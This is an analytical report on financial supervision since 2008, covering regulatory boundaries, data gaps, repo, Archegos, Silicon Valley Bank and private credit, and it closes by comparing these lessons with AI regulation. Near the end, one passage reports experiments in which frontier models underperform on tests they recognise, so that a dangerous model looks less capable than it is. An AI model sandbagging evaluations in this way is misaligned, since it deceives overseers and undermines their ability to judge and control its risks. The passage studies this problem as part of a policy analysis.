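*The Fundamental Principles of Financial Regulation* (Brunnermeier, Crockett and colleagues, 2009), which Goodhart co-wrote, describes how frightened lenders move their money back from unprotected firms to protected ones in a crisis, forcing the unprotected firms to sell assets at whatever price they can get. Risk thus builds up just outside the regulatory boundary during a boom and causes the most damage there at the start of a crisis. Supervisors can therefore look for rapid growth just outside the scope of each new rule. Brunnermeier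 and colleagues thought that many supervisors had been "largely unawares" of the banks' reliance on such vehicles in 2007, and that they had no excuse.

Extending the rules to every firm would remove the boundary between regulated and unregulated firms, but Brunnermeier and colleagues considered total control incompatible with a market economy. They proposed that supervisors identify the firms a key market could not do without and let each choose between shrinking and accepting regulation. They did not expect this to change much at first. They also rejected the idea that regulation had simply not reached far enough, because highly regulated banks were central to the crisis. Conduits fit both parts of their argument, since they held bonds outside the regulatory boundary while a bank inside it promised to pay for them.

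Goodhart and Lastra (2010) point out in *Border problems* that national borders create a similar problem. AIG set up its swaps unit in London, and the Commission criticised the company for also choosing a weak American supervisor. The problem has continued since the crisis. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, later reforms made banks safer but pushed some of the risk into less visible markets. Private credit may be one of them. Legal thresholds for AI developers create a similar regulatory boundary.

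### What officials said they lacked

In April 2009 a working group of the G20, the forum of the largest economies, asked the IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to study what information had been missing. The FSB brings together financial authorities from many countries. The two bodies published *The Financial Crisis and Information Gaps* (2009) that October, with 20 recommendations.

Officials lacked good measures of how much leverage the system contained and where it was, particularly in lightly regulated firms. They knew even less about instruments that transfer risk, such as credit default swaps. They had no useful, timely information on where the risks had ended up or how large they were.

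Data on links between countries were patchy. The IMF surveyed cross-border holdings of securities only once a year, and the quarterly banking statistics of the BIS did not show nonbank financial firms separately. In some emerging markets, exporting companies had taken on large currency risks through contracts booked abroad, and their own authorities did not know about these risks.

The IMF and FSB also wanted to detect crowded trades, in which many large institutions hold the same kind of asset, like the ten banks in the first section, or depend on the same source of funding. They proposed a common reporting template for the largest global institutions, which would let overseers add up different firms' positions.

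National averages hid the extremes. Suppose a country has ten banks with equal assets, nine with leverage of 10 and one with leverage of 40. Their combined assets are 10.8 times their combined capital, so the group looks almost as safe as the nine, even though a 2.5 percent loss would wipe out the tenth bank's capital. The IMF and FSB therefore asked for figures on the spread within each total and on the concentration of risk.

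Other figures, including cross-border exposures and the balance sheets of large firms, existed but arrived too late to help during the crisis. At a conference the two bodies held in July 2009, officials asked for more basic facts about important nonbanks, including their assets, capital and large exposures. The IMF's *Summary of Key Points Made at the Users Conference* also mentions an easy improvement, which was to publish figures that many central banks already had on the volume of lending between banks.

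### Four causes of blindness

These gaps had different causes, and more reporting would have cured only some of them.

In some cases nobody collected the data. In October 1998, the G22, a forum of governments, recommended that a working party study how to compile and publish the international exposures of investment banks, hedge funds and similar investors, but nobody took this forward. Eleven years later, the IMF and FSB recommended revisiting the idea. Closing a gap like this requires someone with the legal power to demand the figures and enough political support to use that power before a crisis.

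In other cases, several agencies each had only part of the information. State regulators supervised AIG's insurance companies, and a small federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, supervised the parent. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York set up a team to study AIG's funding only in August 2008, weeks before the government rescued the company, and met the thrift supervisor that month. The repo market had a similar problem, and American Banker's *No One in Charge of Systemically Risky Repo Market* shows that it persisted after the crisis, when a senator complained that the Federal Reserve, its New York branch and the SEC all had some role in the market but none was in charge. Regulators began collecting fuller repo data only later. Giving each agency more data would not have helped much unless someone was responsible for combining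 it.

Data could also come too late. A month before Lehman Brothers collapsed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out what exposures the firm's derivatives contracts created. Lehman had the contracts, but nobody could work out the exposures from them in time. Even a prompt quarterly report is of limited use for monitoring a firm that borrows overnight, because the firm may have renewed its debt some 60 times since the previous report.

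Finally, officials sometimes had access to information but did not ask about it. C.K. Lee, who ran the thrift supervisor's team for AIG, admitted that "we missed the impact" of the clauses that required AIG to hand over cash. His team had considered the swaps "fairly benign products", according to ProPublica's *Was AIG Watchdog Not Up To The Job?*. The agency also blamed the law. *Thrift regulator hits back at AIG criticisms* reports its position that it had limited oversight of the AIG unit that sold the swaps because credit derivatives were unregulated. Both explanations may be true, but Lee's is more damaging because his team was responsible for understanding the contracts. The Commission found that AIG's own senior managers did not know the terms either.

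Regulators were less likely to ask such questions because they were used to looking at one firm at a time. *Political Economy and the Paradoxes of Macroprudential Regulation* (2022) notes that a simplified belief in efficient markets had reinforced this habit. Conduits are the clearest example. The credit rating agency Moody's published a three-to-five-page report on each conduit it rated, listing the sponsor, the assets and the type of guarantee, and a quarterly spreadsheet covered them all. Acharya and colleagues later built their study on these documents. In 2006, a supervisor with the same spreadsheet and the banks' annual accounts could have calculated how large each bank's guarantees were relative to its capital.

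### Would better data have changed decisions?

The IMF and FSB wrote that the crisis was "not the result of a lack of proper economic and financial statistics". This is a notable concession from organisations that were asking governments for more data, although statisticians also had a reason to deny responsibility. Alfredo Leone of the IMF's statistics department had made the same point at the July conference. *IMF Works to Plug Data Gaps Exposed by Crisis* (Ramirez-Djumena, 2009) reports that John Lipsky, the Fund's second-in-command, gave the gaps more weight there, saying they had played "an important role" in the failure to identify the buildup fully. The head of the statistics department added that users had not known about some important official data.

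The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's conclusions support both views. The Commission considered the crisis avoidable and listed warnings officials had ignored and powers they had not used. The Federal Reserve, for example, could have set stricter standards for mortgage lending. But the Commission also found that officials lacked a clear grasp of the system, partly because important markets were hidden, and that they thought risk had been diversified when it had become concentrated.

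There is little reason to think better data would have helped regulators with conduits. American regulators wrote the favourable capital rule themselves in 2004, after several years of public argument about Enron and accounting. Spanish and Portuguese regulators faced the same kind of vehicle and decided differently. The American regulators may have misjudged how likely a run was, but they must have known that a bank's guarantee required only a tenth of the usual capital.

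The case that better data would have helped is stronger for credit default swaps. A list of the largest sellers of protection on mortgage bonds would have contradicted the belief that the risk was widely spread, and it might have led the New York Fed to look at AIG a year or two earlier. A regulator would still have needed authority to limit the sales, and the law had barred state regulators from doing so.

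Better data would probably have helped most once the crisis had begun. The IMF and FSB wrote that some of the data gaps had affected the course of the crisis. In 2007 and 2008 lenders could not tell which banks held the losses, so they withdrew from both sound and unsound banks. When Bear Stearns's mortgage funds collapsed in June 2007, officials thought the funds were "relatively unique", although many other funds were exposed to the same risks. Accurate figures on exposures would have let officials see how far the trouble could spread, and might have let lenders tell sound borrowers from unsound ones.

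Data that contradict a policy are useful only if someone compares them with the policy. Before the crisis, the Federal Reserve expected the large commercial banks to support shadow banking if it got into trouble. But Citigroup, one of the largest, had already promised its conduits more than its core capital.

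## Has financial monitoring worked better since 2008?

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created two bodies to make comparisons of this kind. The heads of the financial regulators meet in the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), and the Office of Financial Research (OFR) supplies the council with data and analysis. Officials can now see far more of the financial system than in 2007, but some of the new data took more than a decade to arrive, and officials have often failed to act on what they saw.

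### What governments built

Congress created FSOC because each agency had held only part of the information. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the other voting members are the heads of eight federal regulators and an insurance expert. The council cannot regulate firms itself, but it can recommend that a member agency address a danger, or ask Congress for a new law if no agency has the authority. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the council used its formal procedure for advising an agency only once in 15 years, to press for reform of money market funds in 2012. The chair of the SEC had reportedly asked for that recommendation because most of the SEC's commissioners would not vote for the reform. Congress has not acted on any of the few recommendations the council has sent it.

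The council's one strong power is to designate a nonbank firm as systemically important, which places the firm under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Designation requires a two-thirds majority that includes the Treasury secretary.

The OFR can compel financial companies to hand over data, but it cannot tell them how to run their business. It also led the American adoption of the legal entity identifier, a unique code for each company. Without one, a bank may list the same borrower under several names, which makes it hard to add up what the borrower owes. By 2025, issuers around the world had handed out more than 3 million codes.

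Internationally, the 20 recommendations of 2009 became the G20 Data Gaps Initiative, a programme for producing comparable national statistics on debts, securities holdings and cross-border exposures. Central banks also began regular stress tests. In the United States, the Federal Reserve calculates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe recession. The tests also produce useful data, because the banks, which hold over 85 percent of American bank assets, must report details of every corporate loan above $1 million.

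Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment funds that often borrow heavily, reported very little before the crisis. Since 2012, managers of large American hedge funds have reported their borrowing and investments to the SEC on a confidential form, Form PF. Most of these reports are quarterly, which is too slow to track a fund that borrows overnight.

### Nine years to see the repo market

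The repo market shows how long it can take to close a known data gap. American repo trades come in three kinds. In tri-party repo, Bank of New York Mellon holds the securities and settles the trade. In cleared repo, a clearing house stands between borrower and lender and guarantees the deal. In uncleared bilateral repo, the two sides deal directly with each other. Regulators can get nearly all the data on the first two kinds from one company for each, but for the third they have to ask the traders themselves.

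| Kind of repo | Who supplies the data | Start of regular collection | Average outstanding, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-party | Bank of New York Mellon | By 2015 | $3.1 trillion |
| Cleared | The clearing house | 2019 | $4.4 trillion |
| Uncleared bilateral | Financial firms with at least $10 billion of such trades | December 2024 and July 2025 | $5.0 trillion |

Uncleared repo had long been a concern. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which nearly brought down other firms in 1998, had repo trades with 75 counterparties, many of which reportedly did not know how much it had borrowed elsewhere. FSOC called for permanent collection of repo data in 2016. Repo rates spiked in September 2019, and in March 2020 a fall in Treasury prices spread to the repo market. Regulators could not observe large parts of the trading in either episode, according to the Office of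 Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024).

Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* dates the collection of uncleared repo data to 2022, but that was only a pilot in which nine dealers volunteered data on their trades for three days in June. The OFR proposed a permanent rule in January 2023, received more than 30 comment letters, and adopted the rule in May 2024. Brokers and dealers began daily reporting that December, and other large firms followed in July 2025. Full data arrived nine years after the council first requested it, although nobody had disputed the market's importance and the OFR already had the legal power to collect the data.

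The market for uncleared bilateral repo (NCCBR) turned out to be bigger than officials had thought (Risk.net, *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected*). In 2022 the Office of Financial Research (OFR) estimated it at more than $2 trillion. The new data showed $5.0 trillion, out of $12.6 trillion for all American repo, according to the OFR's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025).

The headline somewhat exaggerates the surprise. The new figures include a lot of repo in foreign currencies, most of which entered the data only in July 2025. Researchers had also come close to the right total without the new figures. *The $12 Trillion US Repo Market* (Hempel, Kahn and Shephard, 2025) estimated the size of the whole market from the annual reports of broker-dealers and large bank holding companies, and Brookings puts the uncleared part of the Federal Reserve's estimate at $4.6 trillion.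 An official could therefore have worked out a rough size from existing reports, much as a supervisor in 2006 could have worked out the banks' guarantees to their conduits.

Annual reports could not show who was lending to whom. *Who Participates in Repo?* (Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) combined the three sets of data for the second half of 2025. Money market funds lent $2.9 trillion and borrowed nothing. Hedge funds borrowed $2.8 trillion and lent $1.0 trillion, so their net borrowing was $1.8 trillion. Much of the money went from money market funds to securities dealers in tri-party repo, and from the dealers to hedge funds in uncleared repo. The tri-party data alone would have shown the loans to dealers but not the dealers' loans to hedge funds.

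The haircut on uncleared repo is often zero, so a hedge fund can borrow the full price of a bond. A 2 percent haircut limits the fund to $50 of bonds for each $1 of its own money, while a zero haircut sets no limit. Some lenders protect themselves in other ways, such as taking security against a client's whole portfolio. That may be prudent for an individual lender, but the OFR warns that such arrangements could leave thinner buffers when the market is under stress.

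Better data can also correct a warning. Long before the market turmoil of March 2020, OFR researchers had drawn attention to the basis trade, in which hedge funds use repo to buy Treasury bonds and sell futures on the same bonds, profiting from a small difference in price. Feldberg, a former OFR official, writes in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system* that their research after the turmoil concluded that the trade had not been the biggest contributor to the stress, and offers this as evidence of the office's value. It also shows that finding a real vulnerability before a crisis does not prove that it caused the crisis.

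### Archegos: one client, several banks

Archegos Capital Management, the family office of the former hedge fund manager Bill Hwang, invested in a handful of stocks through total return swaps. In such a swap, the client pays a bank a fee, and the bank pays the client any gain on a share and collects any loss. The bank usually buys the share to protect itself, so the client can have a large stake without appearing among the shareholders.

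Suppose a client wants exposure to $20 billion of one company's shares. It arranges swaps worth $4 billion with each of five banks and gives each bank $600 million as security. The position looks manageable to each bank, which holds security worth 15 percent of it and could probably sell it over a week or two. Then the share price drops 15 percent, which wipes out the security, and the client cannot pay more. All five banks now try to sell. If the price drops by another 10 percent of its original level before they finish, each bank loses about $400 million.

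Archegos, a family office (a firm that manages a single family's wealth), defaulted in March 2021, and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion. *Leverage and derivatives*, a study by Bouveret and Haferkorn for the European Securities and Markets Authority, explains that Archegos had similar swap positions with several dealers. Neither the dealers nor regulators knew its total exposure, partly because family offices are exempt from the reporting rules for funds. This was a gap in regulation, since a hedge fund with the same swaps would have had to report as a fund.

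But the trades themselves were not exempt. European rules adopted in response to the crisis require firms to report derivatives, and Bouveret and Haferkorn could later see in those reports that exposures had grown in the months before Archegos defaulted. Nobody had combined the reports in time. The banks could have demanded more collateral, but only supervisors had the reports that covered all of a client's dealers. Risk.net's *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time* found risk officers sceptical that collecting this data would prevent a repeat.

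Credit Suisse could tell from its own data that it had a problem. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2021), which conducted over 80 interviews in an investigation for the bank's board, concluded that the risks "were identified and were conspicuous" (quoted in Axios, *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management*, 2021). At least half a dozen units were responsible for monitoring such risks. A central register of swaps would have shown how crowded the trade was, but it would probably not have changed the behaviour of a bank that overlooked its own exposure.

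The damage did not spread far. Markets were calm at the time, and the exposed banks had enough capital to absorb their losses. The higher capital requirements introduced since 2008 probably helped more here than monitoring did.

### A known weakness in British pension funds

In September 2022, British pension funds nearly caused a collapse in the market for government bonds. Many had promised to pay pensions decades into the future, and the present cost of those promises rises when interest rates fall. To protect themselves, the funds held long-term government bonds, which gain value when rates fall, and bought some of them with borrowed money, often through repo. If rates rose, the promises became cheaper, but the bonds lost value at once and lenders wanted more collateral within days.

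On 23 September the British government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. Bond yields jumped, and lenders demanded collateral from the funds. To raise cash, the funds sold government bonds, which pushed prices down and led to further demands. Starting on 28 September, the Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds over two and a half weeks.

The Bank had known about this weakness. In 2018, its Financial Policy Committee, the British counterpart to FSOC, had identified borrowing by pension funds as a risk to monitor. But the authorities underestimated how fast yields could rise. Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor of the Bank, told Parliament that 30-year yields had risen more than twice as much in four days as in any comparable period since 2000. Pooled funds, which invested for many small pension schemes, were in the most trouble, because they had to ask each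 scheme for cash and some trustees needed days or weeks to provide it.

A fund could therefore have had enough assets and still failed to deliver them on time. A test that measures only how large a loss a fund can bear would miss this danger. The authorities also had to know how long it took to raise the cash, which depended on things like how often trustees met and who could sign a transfer.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the warning on page 38

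A box on page 38 of FSOC's 2022 annual report described the danger that rising interest rates posed to banks, insurers and pension funds. According to the Congressional Research Service, regulators took no public action before three of the four largest bank failures in American history, which happened in the spring of 2023 largely because of that risk.

Silicon Valley Bank was the first of the three to fail. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and the bonds lost value when rates rose. Most of its deposits were above the government insurance limit. On 9 March 2023, after the bank announced a loss on bond sales, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. For comparison, Washington Mutual's customers withdrew about $19 billion over 16 days in 2008.

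Supervisors at the Federal Reserve had found serious problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it failed in March 2023. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of the failure that April. It counted 31 open supervisory findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as at comparable banks. Supervisors had criticised the bank's plans for a run on deposits and its management of interest-rate risk. But the review concluded that they had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not done enough to make it fix the problems quickly.

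The stress tests did not help either. Silicon Valley Bank had grown so fast that its first test was not due until 2024. An earlier test might well have missed the problem, because the main scenario in 2022 was a deep recession with falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds.

This case is more troubling than Archegos for a supervisor who wants to act early, because finding the problem did not require adding up secret positions at different banks. The supervisors had the legal authority to inspect the bank, understood much of what was wrong and told its managers. They could have restricted its growth or demanded changes by a deadline, but the bank was still profitable, and until the last few days the supervisors could expect to have more time.

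The council's warning was too general to change this. Its annual reports are hundreds of pages long and cover many of the same topics each year. In them, the council usually recommends that agencies keep monitoring a risk or continue their present policies. The Congressional Research Service notes that one could see the reports as providing cover in case something goes wrong: "By identifying every potential threat, nothing is prioritized." The criticism is fair for the interest-rate warning, which named no bank and set no deadline. But with shorter lists, the council would miss more of the dangers that did materialise.

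### Private credit, the present blind spot

Private credit is lending by investment funds and other nonbanks directly to companies, usually medium-sized ones, on privately negotiated terms. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, estimates in its *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (May 2026) that the market was worth $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024. About $1 trillion of this is in the United States, where the market has tripled since 2019. The market grew partly because regulation made some lending less attractive to banks after the crisis, so its growth is partly an example of the boundary problem that Goodhart described.

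Banks still carry some of the risk because they lend to the funds. Official data from five jurisdictions show about $220 billion of bank credit lines, including money the funds have not yet drawn. Estimates from commercial data range from about $270 billion to $500 billion, so the true figure could be more than twice the official one.

The official total combines figures that do not measure the same thing. The euro area figure covers 12 banks and counts only money already drawn. The British figure comes from a one-off exercise in which staff sorted the loans by hand, and it is probably too low. Some of the commercial estimates use a slightly broader definition. Banks' published accounts have not resolved this either. *European banks disclose €120bn of private credit exposure* (Walker, 2026) reports that Deutsche Bank and Barclays disclosed the largest amounts for the first quarter, but that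 gaps in reporting make the banks hard to compare.

Even $500 billion would be a small share of all bank assets. The official figure is less than 0.5 percent of those assets, so even if it doubled, a direct loss would do little harm to the average bank. But averages can mislead here, as they did before 2008. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority studied a sample of banking groups and found that the typical group had lent 0.2 percent of its assets to private credit funds, while the most exposed had lent 4.4 percent.

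### Why nobody can count it

Private credit has no agreed definition, so estimates of its size can differ by trillions of dollars even when analysts agree about the underlying loans. The Financial Stability Board counts direct loans by nonbanks to medium-sized companies. Other definitions add distressed debt, loans that asset managers arrange for insurers, or the whole network of funds and investment vehicles through which the money passes. Feldberg mentions predictions that the market could reach $30 trillion to $40 trillion, which assume that it will expand into infrastructure, consumer loans and even mortgages.

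Suppose a fund lends $100 million to a manufacturer. The fund's manager bundles the loan with others and sells an insurer a security backed by the bundle. A bank has also given the fund a credit line and the manufacturer an overdraft. Under the board's narrow definition, this is $100 million of private credit. A definition that covers the whole network might also count the insurer's security and the bank's credit line, though both depend partly on the same loan. The insurer may report its security as structured finance and the bank may report the overdraft as an ordinary company loan, so neither entry would lead a regulator to the manufacturer.

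European reporting rules make risks in private credit harder to find. Funds have to report their strategies, borrowing and largest exposures, but the form has no category for private credit funds, so they usually end up in a catch-all category with other funds. A fund names only the five main instruments it trades, and many private loans lack a standard identifier, so authorities cannot reliably add up what one company owes to several funds. The rules also cover only a fund's direct investments, so a fund that owns a stake in another fund does not have to report what the second one holds.

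Two American companies, the car-parts maker First Brands and the car lender Tricolor, went bankrupt in late 2025 with debts that their lenders did not fully understand. Off-balance-sheet financing hid how much some of the companies that failed that autumn owed, and fraud appears to have played some role. Some banks had lent to the failed companies directly and also to private credit funds that had lent to them. The creditors came from 11 jurisdictions, and several of the links became fully apparent only after the defaults. Markets absorbed the losses without much trouble, so this was not a systemic crisis, but it is evidence that such debts and links can be hard to see before a default.

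Early in 2026, investors in some private credit funds asked to withdraw large sums, and managers applied existing limits on withdrawals, often 5 percent of the fund per quarter. These limits make a sudden run less likely than at a bank or a money market fund, but investors who need cash may have to sell other assets instead, which could spread trouble to other markets.

In October 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that private credit did not seem to pose additional risks to the financial system at the moment, but that more information was needed (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). Her judgement is reasonable for the direct bank loans that officials can see, but much weaker for the links through insurers and other funds, because those are what the missing information concerns. In June, *Even the Federal Reserve has trouble seeing into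 the nonbank black box* (Vigna, 2026) had made a similar point about the Fed's limited view.

National authorities also cannot always share their data. The Financial Stability Board has the task of monitoring global markets, but legal restrictions kept some of its members' data from it, including a US breakdown of bank loans by type. The board faces the same obstacle with hedge funds. In November, *FSB may need help on hedge fund blindspots* (Wood, 2026) reported that data-sharing rules were hampering attempts to address threats in government bond markets.

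The board has drawn up a list of core measures, such as the funds' borrowing relative to their assets and the share of their investors who can withdraw. It has not yet decided how to calculate them or which countries should report what. If this takes as long as the repo data did, useful figures could be years away.

### The powers that lapsed

FSOC used its power to designate nonbanks four times and later lost or gave up every case.

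| Firm | Designated | Released | Reason for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council no longer considered it a threat |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | It had sold $272 billion of assets and cut short-term funding by 86 percent |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council no longer considered it a threat, though its assets had grown |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court found the designation arbitrary and capricious |

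GE Capital, the lending arm of General Electric, is the best argument for designation. After designation, it shrank and relied less on short-term debt, and the council removed the designation. Steven Mnuchin, then Treasury secretary, argued in 2019 that designation had encouraged all the designated companies to reduce their risks, and that it was good news that none remained on the list.

The other cases fit that account less well. The council first argued that Prudential could threaten the financial system and later argued that it could not, although the company had grown in the meantime. Much of the published evidence was blacked out, so outsiders could not judge whether the risk had fallen. The government appealed the MetLife ruling but dropped the appeal under the first Trump administration. The Federal Reserve never finished the special rules for designated firms, so none of the four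 had to follow them.

The Congressional Research Service gives several reasons why designation became politically hard to sustain. The process was slow and opaque. Three of the four firms were insurers, which could complain that the council had singled them out, while no securities firm was on the list even though investment banks had been central to the crisis. Successive administrations also rewrote the guidance. In 2019 the council made designation a last resort, in 2023 it removed the hurdles added by that change, and in September 2025 it announced another review. There is no public record of the council starting the process for any firm since 2014.

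The council can still designate a firm if enough members agree. But a large private credit manager has little reason to expect designation, so the power probably does little to discourage risk-taking.

### Fewer people to watch

The OFR began President Trump's second term with 196 employees. The Treasury planned to cut the office to 72, citing efficiency and effectiveness. By March 2026 about 100 were left, and the office had announced layoffs to take effect by mid-May, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis*. The data team was down to a few people.

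The Office of Financial Research's budget fell from $119.1 million in fiscal 2024 to $100.5 million in 2025, and the office expected it to fall to $85.5 million in 2026 and $62.0 million in 2027. Nearly all of the drop from 2026 to 2027 reflects the end of severance pay and other one-time costs of the layoffs, and the staff figure for both years is 72.

Republican critics have tried for years to abolish or defund the office, mainly because they say it duplicates others' work. Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced three bills to eliminate it, also objected to the lack of oversight over its fees. Large banks fund the office through a levy, so Congress does not vote on its budget each year. The House passed a version of the 2025 budget bill that would have capped the levy at about $16 million a year, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill.

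The charge that the OFR duplicates others' work is partly right. The Federal Reserve has its own financial stability division and publishes its own reports, and universities do similar research. Other organisations could also recreate the OFR risk measures that use public data. But if the OFR disappeared, another agency would have to collect the uncleared repo data, and it might need new legal authority to do so.

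In June 2025, more than 50 former officials, academics and business leaders, including Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, defended the office in a letter to Congress. They argued that weakening it would be a mistake because crises are so costly and recoveries so slow. Feldberg, who helped write the letter, added that the OFR, FSOC and the Federal Reserve had all said they lacked the data to understand private credit fully. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House provision would reduce the deficit by only $292 million over ten years.

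Some of the cuts undo the 2010 reforms. The OFR ran a shared computing platform where staff from all the council's agencies could analyse data together. It shut the platform down in fiscal 2025, the same year it finally began to receive daily reports on the whole repo market.

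## How far does the comparison between finance and AI hold?

Some scholars want governments to apply the lessons of financial reform to AI. Paech (2026), in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, calls the response to the 2008 financial crisis "the closest thing we have to a manual". The essay summarises *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a working paper for the OECD, which finds six problems common to both fields, including the information gap between supervisors and firms. The comparison is much more useful for deciding who should report what to whom than for estimating how likely a disaster is, because there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from.

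### Familiar problems

In both fields, activity can move to where the rules do not apply. Legal thresholds for AI are mostly based on the computation used to train a model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that developers can also add capability afterwards, for instance by having a model try a problem many times or reason for longer. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that does more work per answer. The AI Act's threshold is 10^25, so the law would presume systemic risk only in the first model. Overseers lose sight of part of the risk in both fields, although banks set up conduits because the capital rule rewarded them, whereas developers would probably use these techniques even without a threshold.

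Private companies also hold most of the important information. Paech's lesson from 2008 is that governments must create reporting duties before a crisis.

AI also resembles finance in its shared exposures. *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have about 88 percent of the market for language models sold to businesses. In August, the FSB (2026) reported that its chair, Andrew Bailey, saw frontier AI's effect on cyber risk as the most immediate concern and wanted technology suppliers shared by many financial firms to become more resilient.

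Finally, firms take more risk in a boom. *The European Union's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Keller, Martins Pereira and Lucas Pires, 2024) distinguishes how firms share systemic risk at a given moment (the cross-sectional dimension) from how it accumulates while business is good (the time dimension). In a credit boom, a cautious bank loses customers to bolder ones. An AI developer that delays a model for more testing may also lose customers. Neither firm would bear all the harm from a disaster it helped to cause.

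### Danger has no unit of account

A supervisor can add one bank's mortgages to another's because both are sums of money. Double-entry accounts also let the supervisor check one firm's books against another's, since a loan is an asset for the lender and a debt for the borrower. If the borrower hides the debt, the loan may still appear in the lender's books. Researchers could estimate the size of the repo market this way before regulators collected full data.

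AI has no equivalent of the checks that balance sheets and lenders provide in banking. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), the most explicit attempt to transfer the banking model to AI, concedes that there is "no accounting identity to audit". If a developer understates what its model can do, the error won't show up as a mismatch in another company's books. Trading partners also don't continuously reprice a developer's risk, as lenders do when they charge a weak bank more.

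*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) finds that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the endpoint of a drug trial or the airworthiness of a plane. *Dark Speculation* (2025) contrasts climate science, which has defined quantities such as sea level rise, with AI, where it is unclear even what an adverse event would look like.

Before 2008, banks and regulators measured financial risk in money but still made serious errors. Banks valued mortgage bonds badly, and regulators counted only a tenth of the value of some guarantees. The eventual losses were also measured in money, so everybody could see which estimates had been wrong. A score for the danger of an AI model may never be tested against actual harm in this way, or may be tested only once.

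### No past catastrophes to count

Financial crises are so rare that statisticians have few to study. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, cite a database in which a typical OECD country is in a systemic crisis one year in 43. They ask whether AI could take over macroprudential supervision, and their doubts apply to any method that learns from data. Every crisis arises from the same three weaknesses: high leverage, a rush for safety under stress, and a system too opaque for its members to trust each other. But the details of each crisis are unique, and supervisors usually discover only afterwards which data mattered. A supervisor who tried to watch everything would receive a great many warnings, most of them false.

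Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors knew about its problems and still did not prevent its failure. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore go too far when they say that authorities are almost by definition surprised by a crisis, since they would otherwise have prevented it. The red-zone study also found useful warning signs, but it could pool data on 50 crises from dozens of countries. Overseers of AI cannot do this, because the most advanced models come from a few companies and spread around the world. There is roughly one system to observe, and it has not yet had a catastrophe.

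Four years without an AI catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk had been 1 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the chance of four years without a catastrophe would be 0.99^4, or 96 percent. At 20 percent a year it would still be 41 percent, and at 53 percent a year about 5 percent. For most of that period, the models were also weaker than today's.

Estimates of AI risk often lack a base rate, the frequency with which an event happens in comparable cases. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that nobody can measure the probability of events that have never occurred, such as the use of AI to create a bioweapon. Even for common harms, the probability depends on how one defines the event. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a billion conversations, the risk in any one conversation is negligible, but if people hold a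 billion conversations a day, somebody will almost certainly receive such advice within a week.

Analysts can instead break a catastrophe into steps and estimate the probability of each. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends this but warns that realistic tests are intractable and that the steps depend on one another. Suppose an attack requires three steps, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts if the steps are independent, but once in ten if the same AI model solves either all three or none. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them. For the most extreme outcomes, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) finds no standard method, only individual judgements.

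Even without estimating the risk, a government can calculate how likely the damage would have to be to justify a precaution. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of damage, it is worth taking when the probability of the damage exceeds 0.1 percent. Officials then have to decide only whether the probability is above that threshold, which is easier than estimating it, though for AI they may disagree even about which side of the threshold it falls on.

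### Faster, and harder to measure

The United States was in the household red zone for five years before its crisis, but Mehta estimates that AI capability cycles last weeks to quarters. If an AI overseer took nine years to collect data, as American regulators did for repo, the data would cover models that nobody uses any more.

Measuring risk can also change the behaviour being measured. Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern tends to break down once authorities use it for control. Danielsson and Uthemann apply this to financial rules, arguing that indicators stop working because firms adapt. AI developers can adapt in the same way, but AI models may also respond to being tested, which a mortgage cannot do. Experiments that Mehta cites found that frontier models can underperform on tests they recognise, which would make a dangerous model look less capable than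 it is.

Paech also points to a political difference. After 2008, financial supervisors in different countries could at least agree that they wanted stability. Governments regulating digital technology disagree about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation, and better technical standards will not settle those disputes.

### Is the AI Act's systemic risk really systemic?

These differences help to explain a common complaint about the AI Act, that its risk concepts concern individual systems or sectors, while finance is concerned with the stability of the whole. Hacker and colleagues cite two earlier works for this view. Both support it, but less directly than the citation suggests.

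Keller and colleagues argue that the Act's "high risk" category leaves out financial systemic risk, such as the danger created when many banks rent their AI from the same few suppliers. However, they discuss the Commission's original proposal and cover events only up to February 2023, before legislators had added a category for systemic risk. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) addresses that category as it stood in a provisional agreement. Kutterer found no common method for defining systemic risk and considered the definitions circular. The definitions also do not explain how a failure would spread.

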